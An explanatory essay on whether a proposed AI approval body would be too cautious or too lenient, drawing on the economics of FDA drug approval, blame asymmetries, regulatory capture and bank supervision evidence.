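# Would an AI approval body be too cautious or too lenient?

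## The two ways an approval body can err

An approval body is an agency whose permission a firm needs before it may sell, release or operate a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs, the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Such an agency can err by letting through a product that does more harm than good, or by holding back one that would have done more good than harm. Economists have long predicted that agencies will be too cautious, arguing that the public blames officials for harm they allowed but seldom notices benefits they withheld. Others have argued for at least as long that agencies will be too lenient because they come to serve the firms they oversee.

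Whether an AI approval body would be too cautious or too lenient is a practical question in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers of advanced models to obtain approval before every release. A June 2026 executive order already set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These reviews may not be entirely voluntary in practice, since Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as "in effect formalizing" what the administration does now.

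### What an approval body does

Two powers make up approval regulation, on the definition that Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give in *An FDA for AI?*. The regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as putting it on sale, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. (Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has also written a history of the FDA.)

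For a new drug, the process begins years before any official decision. A company develops a molecule and tests it on animals, then on people, first for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers and later for safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA follows these trials on roughly the company's own schedule, though in less detail. The company compiles the results and manufacturing data into a massive application, which FDA reviewers examine before the agency decides. If the agency approves the drug, it continues to monitor it and can order more trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, revise the label, or take the drug off the market.

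An agency can reverse a drug approval to some degree, and people's use of the drug produces evidence that might lead the agency to do so. A refusal produces much less evidence, because nobody takes the drug. Approval is harder to reverse for AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download, since no agency can recall the copies.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the testing requirement and the veto strengthen each other. Companies follow the agency's instructions on how to run a trial because they need the results to win approval. They also test more than they otherwise would, since the agency's standard is probably higher than their own and companies with other products in development have reason to stay in good standing with it. Most of the system's cost comes from these tests rather than from the decision itself. Counting an agency's mistakes from its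 list of refusals therefore misses any product that a firm dropped partway through testing.

Other kinds of rule let the firm decide whether to release a product. Under liability law, a company can sell what it likes but must pay compensation if a court later holds it responsible for an injury. Disclosure rules require it to publish or report information. For example, a House draft of June 2026 would have required AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report accidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FDA inspects much of the food supply, but food products do not generally need its permission to go on sale, as Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. These kinds of rule can apply together, and a drug company faces nearly all of them.

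Some proposals would require evaluation before release but not approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute concludes that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. A shortage of reviewers delays products when an agency must explicitly approve them, but lets them through unexamined when a missed deadline counts as consent.

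### False approval and false refusal

An approval body can err by approving a product whose harm exceeds its benefit (a *false approval*) or by blocking or delaying one whose benefit exceeds its harm (a *false refusal*).

A hypothetical heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause 100 through liver damage. An agency that delays it for two years makes a false refusal, and a net 1,800 more people die. If the drug instead prevented 100 deaths a year and caused 1,000, approving it would be a false approval, and a net 900 more people would die for every year it stayed on the market.

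In the first version, approving the drug is the right decision even though the drug kills 100 people a year. Deaths from an approved product therefore don't prove that the agency was wrong to approve it, although they will look like proof to the families. The agency also never has figures this exact. It has estimates from trials, and on any given evidence a higher bar means fewer false approvals and more false refusals. More testing can reduce both, but it takes time, and if the drug is the good one, 75 more people die for each extra month of testing.

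Individual errors are unavoidable, so the interesting question is which errors an approval body tends to make. *Overcaution* is a tendency to make too many false refusals, and *laxity* is a tendency to make too many false approvals. How many is too many depends on the harms and benefits to the public, not just on the number of errors. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses nine products for every one it wrongly approves. If each of the nine would have saved ten lives and the one it approved kills a thousand people, the refusals lead to 90 deaths and the approval to 1,000, so it would be odd to call caution the agency's main problem.

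Weighing these errors is harder for AI than for drugs. Drug reviewers mostly know where to look, and harms such as liver toxicity have a large research literature and established statistics. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI involves "deep ambiguity" about harms, meaning that nobody has well-founded probabilities for them. If two people's estimates of the worst case differ a hundredfold, one could judge the same decisions too cautious and the other too lenient without either making a mistake in reasoning.

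Many authors in the technical literature call these errors "Type I" and "Type II", the statistical terms for rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one. The labels depend on which hypothesis an author starts from. A false approval is a Type I error if the hypothesis is "this drug is unsafe", but a Type II error if it is "this drug is safe". Authors have used the labels both ways, so plain names such as "false approval" are clearer.

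### What counts as capture

Laxity is a pattern in an agency's decisions. Capture is one possible cause, and a much more specific accusation than people usually intend by the word. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term only where regulation, as written or enforced, repeatedly turns from the public interest toward the interest of the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

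They derive a test from the definition. Anyone alleging capture should first offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the public needed from the rule that is specific enough for a critic to refute. The accuser should then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, the accuser should show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to be a plausible cause of a good part of it.

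An agency could approve the bad heart drug for several reasons. The trial might have been sound but misleading by chance, or the agency might have had too few reviewers to read the application properly. Elected officials might also have chosen leniency as a policy, telling the agency to move faster because patients wanted new treatments. None of these is capture, which would require the company to have influenced the agency, or the legislators who wrote its rules, until the standard was weakened. The approval looks the same from outside in every case, but the remedies differ. A larger budget, for example, would not stop an official from favoring an applicant in the hope of being hired by it. The distinction matters for AI in particular because a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead of China's might be lenient with them without any prompting from the companies.

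The last part of the test rules out a lot of familiar evidence. Carpenter and Moss think it proves little that an industry benefits from a regulation, because the benefit could also come from bureaucratic drift, coincidence, mistakes or a good rule that happens to suit the industry. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

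Evidence of intent can also fall short of proving capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the country's first national regulator. He wrote that the commission could be made useful to the railroads and would favor them more as it got older. Scholars have quoted Olney's letter ever since as evidence of capture. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it establishes that one interested observer predicted the commission would side with the railroads, but not whether it did.

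This standard is demanding, and they concede that it may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common problem. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business until it was abolished, probably the nearest thing to a proven American case, but they still have doubts about the evidence on industry intent and action.

The first part of the test is hard to apply because somebody has to say what the public interest was. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests reading it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works fairly well for drugs. But the United States does not yet have a statute setting out when a frontier AI model may be released, so a critic who thinks the federal reviews favor the companies must supply and defend a standard.

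Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the good a regulation does but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. If they are right, finding industry influence at an agency is a reason to repair the agency, but not nearly enough reason to close it.

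### Why the record is hard to read

The question is hard to settle by counting the errors approval bodies have made in the past, because the two kinds of error leave very different evidence.

When an approved product fails conspicuously, governments investigate. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, President Obama appointed a national commission within about a month. Such investigators can take testimony and obtain internal emails. Delayed approvals rarely prompt comparable investigations. People who die waiting for a good heart drug die of heart disease, as they would have if the drug had never been invented, so there is no single event to investigate. Researchers can estimate the number of deaths, for example by comparing countries that approved the same drug at different times, but they have no witnesses to interview. We would therefore expect to find many official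 reports on false approvals and hardly any on false refusals, even if false refusals were more common.

The imbalance extends to evidence of capture. Proof of intent tends to be in private correspondence, which mostly becomes public after a disaster. If an industry quietly got its way on a rule that never led to one, there may be no public trace of its influence. Accusations appear quickly. Less than two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist called the responsible agency a rubber stamp for BP and a striking example of capture. Carpenter and Moss cite that column as one of many such charges that followed the oil spill and the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They say solid evidence seldom accompanied the charges, but they don't say the charges were wrong.

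Hindsight also distorts judgments about approvals. Investigators of a failed product often find a warning in its file that somebody overruled, which makes the approval look reckless. Judging whether it was reckless requires knowing how many other products drew a similar warning, won approval anyway and turned out fine, but commissions of inquiry have little reason to examine those cases. Even if 199 out of 200 such products turned out fine, whether the reviewers acted reasonably depends on how bad the one failure was.

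Strict regulation can also benefit part of an industry, because a costly requirement hurts a small newcomer more than a large firm that has already paid to comply. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote that large textile companies, having met the federal limits on cotton dust in their mills, had stopped pressing for changes to them, presumably because the expense now kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss are not persuaded, since the limits might have lasted through inertia, because American law is hard to change, or because the public liked them. But they accept that a rule can work this way, and if the firms brought it about on purpose, it would be a case of capture even though the regulator looked tough. A demanding test regime for AI models could have the same effect if only the richest laboratories could afford to pass it. It would then in effect falsely refuse their smaller rivals'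 models, many of which would never be submitted.

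## Why regulators are expected to be too cautious

False approvals leave more evidence than false refusals, and officials know this when they decide. Milton and Rose Friedman based their case against the FDA on this point in a passage of *Free to Choose* (1980), reprinted in American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA*. They argue that an official who approves a drug that kills or cripples people will be named on every front page, while hardly anyone will find out if the official refuses a drug that would have saved many lives. The company will object, but the public will put that down to greed. The patients who might have protested will be dead, and their families cannot know that an official's caution was the reason.

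The Friedmans think that anyone in the job, even "with the best will in the world", would reject or delay many good drugs. When readers told Milton Friedman they wanted to keep the FDA but change how it behaved, he replied that this was like wanting a cat that barks. In his view, the agency's behavior follows from the pressures on it, so replacing the staff would change little. Changing the pressures could help, and the Friedmans believe the FDA did far less harm before Congress tightened the drug law in 1962.

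Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, writes in *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the people who die waiting for a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, he and Daniel Klein contrast them with a boy in Michigan killed by a new drug's side effects, whose parents can be interviewed on television. Klein and Tabarrok think wrongly refusing a drug may be a worse error than wrongly approving one, because it is less likely to be corrected. Tabarrok adds that strictness also leads companies to develop fewer drugs, since larger trials are more expensive.

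An agency could therefore do more harm than good even if weakening it would let more dangerous drugs through. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in the 1970s that this was true of the FDA. He wrote that losses from bad drugs "appear to have been trivial compared to gains from innovation" (quoted in Mulligan 2022, *Peltzman Revisited*).

### Blame weights

A short formula captures the argument. Suppose a product will do harm H with probability p, and will otherwise bring benefit B. The public does better with approval when

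p × H < (1 − p) × B.

An official who expects more blame for one error than for the other multiplies the harm by a blame weight a and the benefit by a blame weight b, and approves when

a × p × H < b × (1 − p) × B.

Solving for p shows that the official approves any product whose probability of harm is below bB / (aH + bB). Doubling both a and b does not change this threshold, because it depends only on their ratio for given values of B and H.

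Suppose a product's possible harm is ten times its possible benefit (H = 10B). An official who weighs the two equally approves it if the probability of harm is at most 1 in 11, or 9.1%, which is also the right limit for the public. If the official counts a lost benefit at only a fifth of its true size (a = 1, b = 0.2), the limit falls to 0.2 / 10.2, or about 2%.

If 100 products each have a 5% chance of doing harm, on average five of them do harm worth 50B in total and the other 95 bring benefits worth 95B, so the public would gain 45B from approving them all. The official weighs harm of 50B against a benefit of only 19B and refuses them all. This official still makes the right decision on products whose chance of harm is below 2% or above 9.1%. The damage from the bias depends on how many products fall in between, which the formula doesn't show.

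In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) weight the deaths a drug causes relative to the lives it saves. At a weight of 1.5, a drug with a 10% chance of killing the patient would need at least a 15% chance of saving them to be acceptable. They would set the weight at 1, which maximizes the patient's chance of survival, and they think the FDA's weight is higher. But they also observe that many people regard a death caused by taking a drug as worse than a death caused by going without it.

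If the public holds that view, some of the official's caution reflects the public's preferences rather than bias. A ratio of 1.5 would lower the public's limit in the example from 9.1% to about 6.3%. An official who stops at 2% would still be too cautious, but by less than in the original comparison.

### Approval as learning

The formula lets the official only approve or reject, but a real agency can also ask for more data. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models approval as a decision about when to stop learning. The agency doesn't know the rate at which a drug harms people, so it starts with a guess based on past drugs and improves it as trial results come in. The agency gains politically from approving the drug, and it gains more when more patients need the drug and press for it. After approval, it loses reputation in proportion to the harm the drug does.

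In Carpenter's notation, the harm observed in trials by time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. The agency gains A from approval and discounts the future at rate δ. Harm that continues at rate μ forever has a present value of μ/δ, so an agency with perfect information would approve any drug with μ below δA. An agency that is still learning sets a stricter limit and relaxes it toward δA as its uncertainty shrinks.

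A hypothetical case shows why waiting can be valuable. Suppose approving a drug would bring the agency a benefit of 10 and a harm of either 2 or 14, with equal probability. Approving it today has an average net value of 2, so a simple cost-benefit test favors approval. But suppose one more trial would reveal the true harm, and the delay would reduce the drug's net value by a tenth. The agency could then approve the drug only if the harm is 2. Waiting would give it a 50% chance of gaining 7.2, for an average of 3.6, which is better than approving today.

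That calculation treats approval as final. The FDA can legally withdraw a drug, but Carpenter's model assumes that approval is still "reputationally irreversible". In the model, withdrawing a drug doesn't restore the agency's reputation, because observers conclude that the agency was wrong to approve the drug.

The public's position differs because withdrawal prevents further injuries. Suppose the same figures describe the public's gains and losses, ordinary use reveals the danger as fast as a trial would, and withdrawal prevents nine-tenths of the bad version's effects. Approving today is then worth 3.8 to the public, compared with 3.6 for waiting, but still only 2 to the agency. The agency would wait too long even though it weighed harm and benefit equally. The model therefore suggests a source of overcaution other than giving extra weight to harms that bring blame, though Carpenter doesn't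 present it as proof that the FDA is too slow.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser go further and argue that uncertainty can be a reason to try a drug. In one of their examples, a patient needs treatment in two periods. An old drug works half the time. A new one is also estimated to work half the time, but it could turn out to be much better or worse. A patient who starts with the new drug, and goes back to the old one if it fails, can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, compared with 1.00 for a patient who stays on the old drug. The gain comes from being able to switch, so the argument is much weaker for a product that can't be withdrawn after release.

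Carpenter's model also implies that firms that have submitted many products get faster reviews, even in the basic version, where the agency's gain from approving a drug doesn't depend on which firm submitted it. Past submissions give the agency information about a firm's products, so it begins each new review less uncertain and finishes sooner. This can help even a firm with a somewhat worse safety record than average, because the agency has a fair idea of how bad that firm's products are but knows nothing about a newcomer's.

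Patients also affect how long approval takes. The agency's gain from approving a drug depends on the number of patients without a treatment multiplied by the number of people who will lobby for each of them. The first drug for a disease with well-organized patients is therefore approved fastest. Once those patients have an effective drug, most of them stop pressing for new ones, and the next drug takes longer unless it is a big enough improvement.

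AIDS patients behaved in roughly this way, blaming the FDA for delay and a drug manufacturer for high prices. They swamped the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing the drug ddI, which it then approved quickly. They also chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange over the price of another drug, AZT, and its manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

Some statistical evidence supports the claim about firms. Carpenter cites a study by Mary Olson of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, in which firms with more employees, more research and more applications got faster decisions. The same pattern would appear if the agency were captured, or if big firms tended to make better drugs. Carpenter proposes a way to separate familiarity from capture. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of size should shrink once researchers account for how many applications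 each firm has made before. Whichever explanation is right, an agency that is cautious on average can still be more cautious toward some firms than others, and waiting is hardest on small newcomers.

### Who can complain

Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, makes nearly the opposite prediction from the Friedmans. In the model in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), an official decides whether a client gets a benefit. Supervisors can't check every case, so they concentrate on those that draw a complaint. Clients complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they wrongly get the benefit, so an official who wants to avoid an investigation has a reason to say yes. Prendergast cites a press report that American tax auditors became timid and opened far fewer investigations after oversight of their agency increased.

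In the model, an agency can best counter this temptation by ignoring some justified complaints, checking more of the cases that nobody complained about, and letting officials take longer so that they are more certain of their decisions. This makes the agency slow, unresponsive and more inclined to correct errors that help the client than errors that hurt the client. These measures are unnecessary if officials have little to fear from an investigation. Otherwise, some of the behavior that critics take as evidence of overcaution may be needed to stop officials from giving in.

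For an approval body, the nearest equivalent to the client is the company applying, which learns of a refusal immediately and can afford good lawyers. If only companies could complain, we would expect officials to approve too much. The Friedmans predict caution because they think the complaints that hurt officials come from people injured by approved products, and that the public discounts anything the company says. Both arguments assume that officials try to avoid complaints, but they differ on whose complaints count.

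Prendergast develops the point in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007). A 2004 draft of the paper gives the example of a shop assistant who makes random mistakes with change. Customers point out only the mistakes that leave them short, so they can benefit from the assistant's carelessness. The same asymmetry affects whom an agency should hire. A patient considering heart bypass surgery wants it only if it is medically justified, so an official who sympathizes with the patient will work hard to get the answer right. Tax cheats would rather the official knew less, so in such cases officials who are somewhat hostile to their clients get better results for the agency.

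A company with a doubtful product is in some ways more like a tax cheat than a patient, although the prospect of lawsuits makes it less so. An approval body may therefore need skeptical reviewers, and their skepticism alone doesn't show that its decisions are too strict. But it is difficult to hire reviewers with the right degree of skepticism. Prendergast finds that an agency that can't observe job applicants' leanings can end up with both the people it most wants and the people it least wants, while those in the middle go elsewhere.

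### Testing the premise

Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, has described officials' fear of being blamed for approvals. He led the team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin, and the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying that if anything went wrong, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Klein and Tabarrok quote Miller as calling this typical of the agency. His account is good evidence that the motive existed, but it is one critic's recollection and doesn't show how often the motive decided a case.

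The Friedmans rely on the example of Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who held up thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. President Kennedy gave her a gold medal, but her refusal was correct, so the example doesn't show an official being rewarded for refusing a good drug. It still supports their argument somewhat, because officials can't be sure in advance whether a refusal is correct, and mistaken refusals rarely come to light.

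The claim that officials face no penalty for delay is weaker. On October 11, 1988, AIDS activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs, according to Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Two weeks is a short time to design a new procedure, so the agency had probably begun work on it before the protest. According to a summary of an interview with Peltzman on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006), he regards the episode as proof of how badly the system works, because dying patients needed an enormous political effort to get relief and everyone else just has to wait. Klein and Tabarrok call the episode a rare exception.

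I think it is more than that. The FDA also changed its rules for other life-threatening illnesses. Carpenter told WNYC Studios, in *The Life and Times of the FDA*, that the agency's decisions have generally become faster over 50 years, partly because it sometimes relaxes its evidence requirements when a disease is severe and has no treatment. Officials can evidently come to put more weight on the harm from delay, so their caution is less fixed than the comparison with cats implies.

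Tabarrok's article also reports Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo's calculation of how strict drug trials should be. The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the best figure was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients with advanced disease within five years, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. Tabarrok takes this as evidence that regulators are too cautious, because the standard is far too strict for some diseases and only slightly too lenient for others. That is fair, but fear of blame doesn't obviously explain why the standard would be too lenient for a disease such as prostate cancer. Some of the error may come from applying one convention to very different illnesses.

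### When the prediction should fail

Regulators are expected to be too cautious only when the harm from a bad approval is visible, people can trace it to the agency, those who lose from delay stay quiet, and the applicant lacks powerful backers.

Regulators are expected to be too cautious mainly when harm is visible. Thalidomide caused striking injuries that doctors were likely to notice, but a drug that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks among the elderly might kill more people without any family suspecting it. Officials would have little to fear from approving such a drug, so a would fall toward b and most of the predicted caution would disappear. If a fell below b, the formula would predict laxity. Harm that appears only after the responsible official retires should have a similar effect. If an AI model made fraud slightly more common, the harm would be hard to blame on the model's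 approval, whereas it might be easy if the model disabled a hospital's computers.

If officials worry most about decisions that can be traced to them, we would expect them to be strict about what their agency formally approves and much less concerned about uses for which others share responsibility. This fits how the FDA treats drugs prescribed for uses it never reviewed. Doctors often prescribe drugs this way, and such uses account for about half of all use of anticancer chemotherapy drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the agency mostly ignores the practice, though it is otherwise averse to uncertainty. The law is part of the reason, since it leaves prescribing largely to doctors. A rule that lets a product through when the agency misses a deadline would also weaken officials' incentive for caution, because none of them would have approved it.

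*Silent losers.* If people waiting for a product know about it and organize, b rises and they get faster decisions, while less organized groups wait as before. The harm from delay can also become visible without a campaign, as it did when governments published daily counts of Covid deaths. Mulligan finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But attention didn't speed up everything, and American Experiment complained during the same pandemic that regulators were obstructing tests and masks. Enough pressure from patients can also make false approval the predicted error. Carpenter points out that some patients who testify that a drug helped them may be describing a placebo effect, and an agency that believed them would overrate the drug.

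The Friedmans' official can ignore the company because nobody powerful takes its side. That changes if the company can appeal to the politicians who set the agency's budget and appoint its head. A refusal then has an easily identified victim who complains immediately, so b rises, possibly above a. Carpenter models a version of this in which a firm's political influence increases what the agency gains from approval. This shortens the firm's wait and enlarges the advantage of being first into a market. The same agency could therefore be too lenient with an influential applicant and too cautious with one that lacks influence, even if their products were identical.

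## Why regulators are expected to favor the firms they regulate

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that regulated industries usually have powerful backers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He regarded rules that really hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

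Stigler argued that firms have more reason than their customers to get involved in politics. Suppose a rule would bring five firms $100 million a year and cost 50 million customers $3 each. The customers would lose $150 million in total and would easily win a vote on that rule alone. But they vote for representatives who decide hundreds of questions, and few will spend an evening finding out how a representative voted on a matter worth $3. Each firm has $20 million a year at stake and can afford lobbyists and campaign contributions. Most customers won't notice when a representative protects them from such a rule, but Stigler wrote that a representative who turns down ten large industries will find all ten working to elect someone more accommodating.

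Peltzman (1976) formalized this argument in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* and developed a limit that Stigler had mentioned only in passing. A bigger transfer provokes more opposition, and the winners have to spend more to quiet it. If the rule cost each customer $300, some of them would organize and a rival politician might take up their cause. An industry should therefore get only part of what it wants, and it should do best when the loss to each person is small.

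Stigler was writing about prices, quotas and permission to enter a market, but his reasoning applies fairly well to product safety. Before approval, the people a dangerous product might hurt are scattered, and each faces a small risk that they probably haven't heard of, while the applicant knows exactly what it would lose if refused. But once the product has injured identifiable people, they have a great deal at stake and can organize. Stigler's theory describes the stage before approval, while the Friedmans' official fears the later one.

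The blame formula covers both excessive caution and excessive leniency. An official approves any product whose probability of harm is below bB / (aH + bB), where H is the possible harm, B is the possible benefit, and a and b are the weights the official puts on harm and on lost benefit. When the possible harm is ten times the possible benefit (H = 10B), the right limit for the public is 9.1%, and an official who counts lost benefits at a fifth of their size has a limit of about 2%. If the official instead counts the harm at a fifth of its size and the benefit in full (a = 0.2, b = 1), the limit rises to 1 / (2 + 1), or 33%.

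If 100 products each have a 20% chance of doing harm, on average 20 of them will do 200B of harm in total, and the other 80 will bring 80B of benefits. Approving them all would leave the public 120B worse off. This official approves every one because he or she counts only 40B of the harm, which is less than the 80B of benefits.

Stigler's best evidence comes from state limits on truck weight. Every American state had such limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He predicted looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks, and the three factors together accounted for about half the variation between states. The predictions did less well for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road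 quality could have been chance.

The most telling cases are Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Protecting the roads can't explain that difference. Stigler's evidence on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and veterinarians was weaker. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results weren't robust. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) treats his argument as compelling but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

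### How firms influence officials

Stigler concentrated on politicians, who remain an obvious route to influence over an agency. A firm supports legislators, who then press the agency through the committees that oversee it. Money can also reach the agency more directly. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded partly by their fees. According to James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, it appeared to court fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax regulation (*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, 2014). It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that the bank looked sounder than it was. An agency has an incentive to compete for fees in this way only if firms can choose another regulator, so an approval body that no firm can avoid should be less exposed to it.

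Agencies also depend on firms for information. The applicant has usually designed the product and run the tests, and the agency may not have enough staff to check the results. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who observes that American agencies must take every submission into account, which lets interest groups overwhelm them with complicated material. An overloaded agency might delay its decision rather than be lenient. But if it faces a deadline, or the firm's supporters are asking about the delay, the easiest option is to accept the firm's analysis.

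Kwak's own contribution is the idea of *cultural capture*, in which officials adopt the industry's view of the world without being offered anything. He thinks people are more likely to accept a view from someone they consider part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone they know socially. Psychologists and economists have found such effects even when group or status is assigned arbitrarily. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, participants offered more money to people labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the labels were effectively random.

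Bank regulators and bankers have much in common. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, and Kwak describes the two sides as "really the same people, only at different points in their careers". In 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank, an executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

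Cultural capture is a plausible explanation, but Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it decided the outcome. Financial deregulation had respectable arguments behind it, and regulators may have found them convincing. A shared outlook can also work against firms. People who join the Environmental Protection Agency tend to care about the environment, and critics sometimes accuse the agency of being too close to environmental groups. Which side benefits depends on whom an agency hires and whom its staff spend time with. A new AI approval body would probably have to recruit many of its technical staff from AI companies or the circles around them, because few other people would understand the products.

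### Keeping the firm quiet

Officials may favor a firm even if they want nothing from it and don't share its views. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), the Oxford economist Clare Leaver uses a model to show how this could happen. The officials in the model want to make good decisions but also want other people to think they are competent. The firm knows whether a decision was right, and it tells officials it will complain publicly if they are wrongly tough but say nothing if they are wrongly generous.

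Suppose half of all officials are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half read it correctly 60% of the time. Outsiders can't tell them apart. If every official followed the evidence, outsiders would put the chance that an official was able at 60% after a tough decision proved right and at 20% after one proved wrong. A generous decision would reveal nothing about the official's ability, so the estimate would stay at 50%.

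A less able official who is tough can expect an average rating of 44% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%), less than the 50% from being generous. An able official can expect 56% from being tough, so has no reason to avoid it. If reputation matters enough to them, less able officials will therefore sometimes be generous when the evidence favors being tough. They won't always do this, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as a sign of ability, and being tough would become attractive again.

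The bias arises because the firm stays silent about mistakes in its favor. If it publicized every mistake, weak officials could not hide theirs by favoring the firm, and they would follow the evidence. The same officials would be too strict if only mistakes in the firm's favor became public, which is close to the Friedmans' prediction. Leaver expects the bias toward the firm to shrink as more informed groups take an interest.

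Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices, using 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. When a utility's costs fall, a commission can open a review to lower its prices, or favor the utility by doing nothing. Leaver reasoned that commissioners on short terms would worry more about their reputations, because they would be looking for their next job sooner, and so would open fewer reviews when costs fell. A model in which firms bribe commissioners predicts the opposite, because firms gain more from bribing a commissioner who will serve longer.

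The results favored the first prediction. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a review being about 6 percentage points more likely, and about 12 points more likely where the cost figures gave the strongest grounds for a price cut. Each additional year was also associated with electricity bills roughly $20 lower per household per year. The share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64% to 5% in the five states that changed their terms during the period, nearly all by shortening them, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms.

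Leaver concludes that the data "soundly reject the capture hypothesis", but her test covers only the version in which long terms make officials easier to buy. Longer terms may also free commissioners from the politicians who appoint them, in which case the same data would be consistent with industry pressure through those politicians. Her records also don't consistently show whether the commission or the utility asked for a review, though she controls for things that would make a utility ask. A firm that deliberately threatens to embarrass officials to get softer treatment is acting with intent, so minimal squawk behavior might well count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

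Many reformers want short terms and limits on later employment to keep officials from getting too close to an industry. In Leaver's model, however, short terms make matters worse, because officials then depend more on what outsiders think of them.

### Evidence from individual decisions

Banking allows an unusually clean comparison of strict and lenient regulators because two sets of officials apply the same rules to the same banks. Since the 1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank can't choose the more lenient supervisor in a bad year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings the two gave from 1996 to 2010, on a scale from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest.

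Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors made 38%. State supervisors partly offset this by making 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, which leaves supervisors the most room for judgment.

The evidence points more toward lax state supervisors than overcautious federal ones. The gap in strictness was larger in states where more banks failed. Banks that federal supervisors had rated more harshly than state supervisors were more likely to get into serious trouble later, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that difference raised the likelihood by 40%. Lending grew no more slowly under federal supervision, so the strictness didn't obviously hurt borrowers in the short run. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim proof, because states differ in other ways and the ideal number of troubled banks isn't zero.

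State supervisors were more lenient with banks when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap in leniency between state and federal supervisors by about half. State supervisors were also more lenient in states that spent less on training and had fewer experienced examiners. Hopes of a job in banking don't seem to explain the leniency, because the states whose examiners most often moved into finance were less lenient than the others.

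Regulators may be lenient with banks to protect local jobs, even if the banks do nothing to encourage it. Voters might share that motive, but it can make supervision lax in a recession, when banks are most likely to need a strict examiner. A national government could have a similar reason to go easy on its own AI companies if it thought the economy depended on them.

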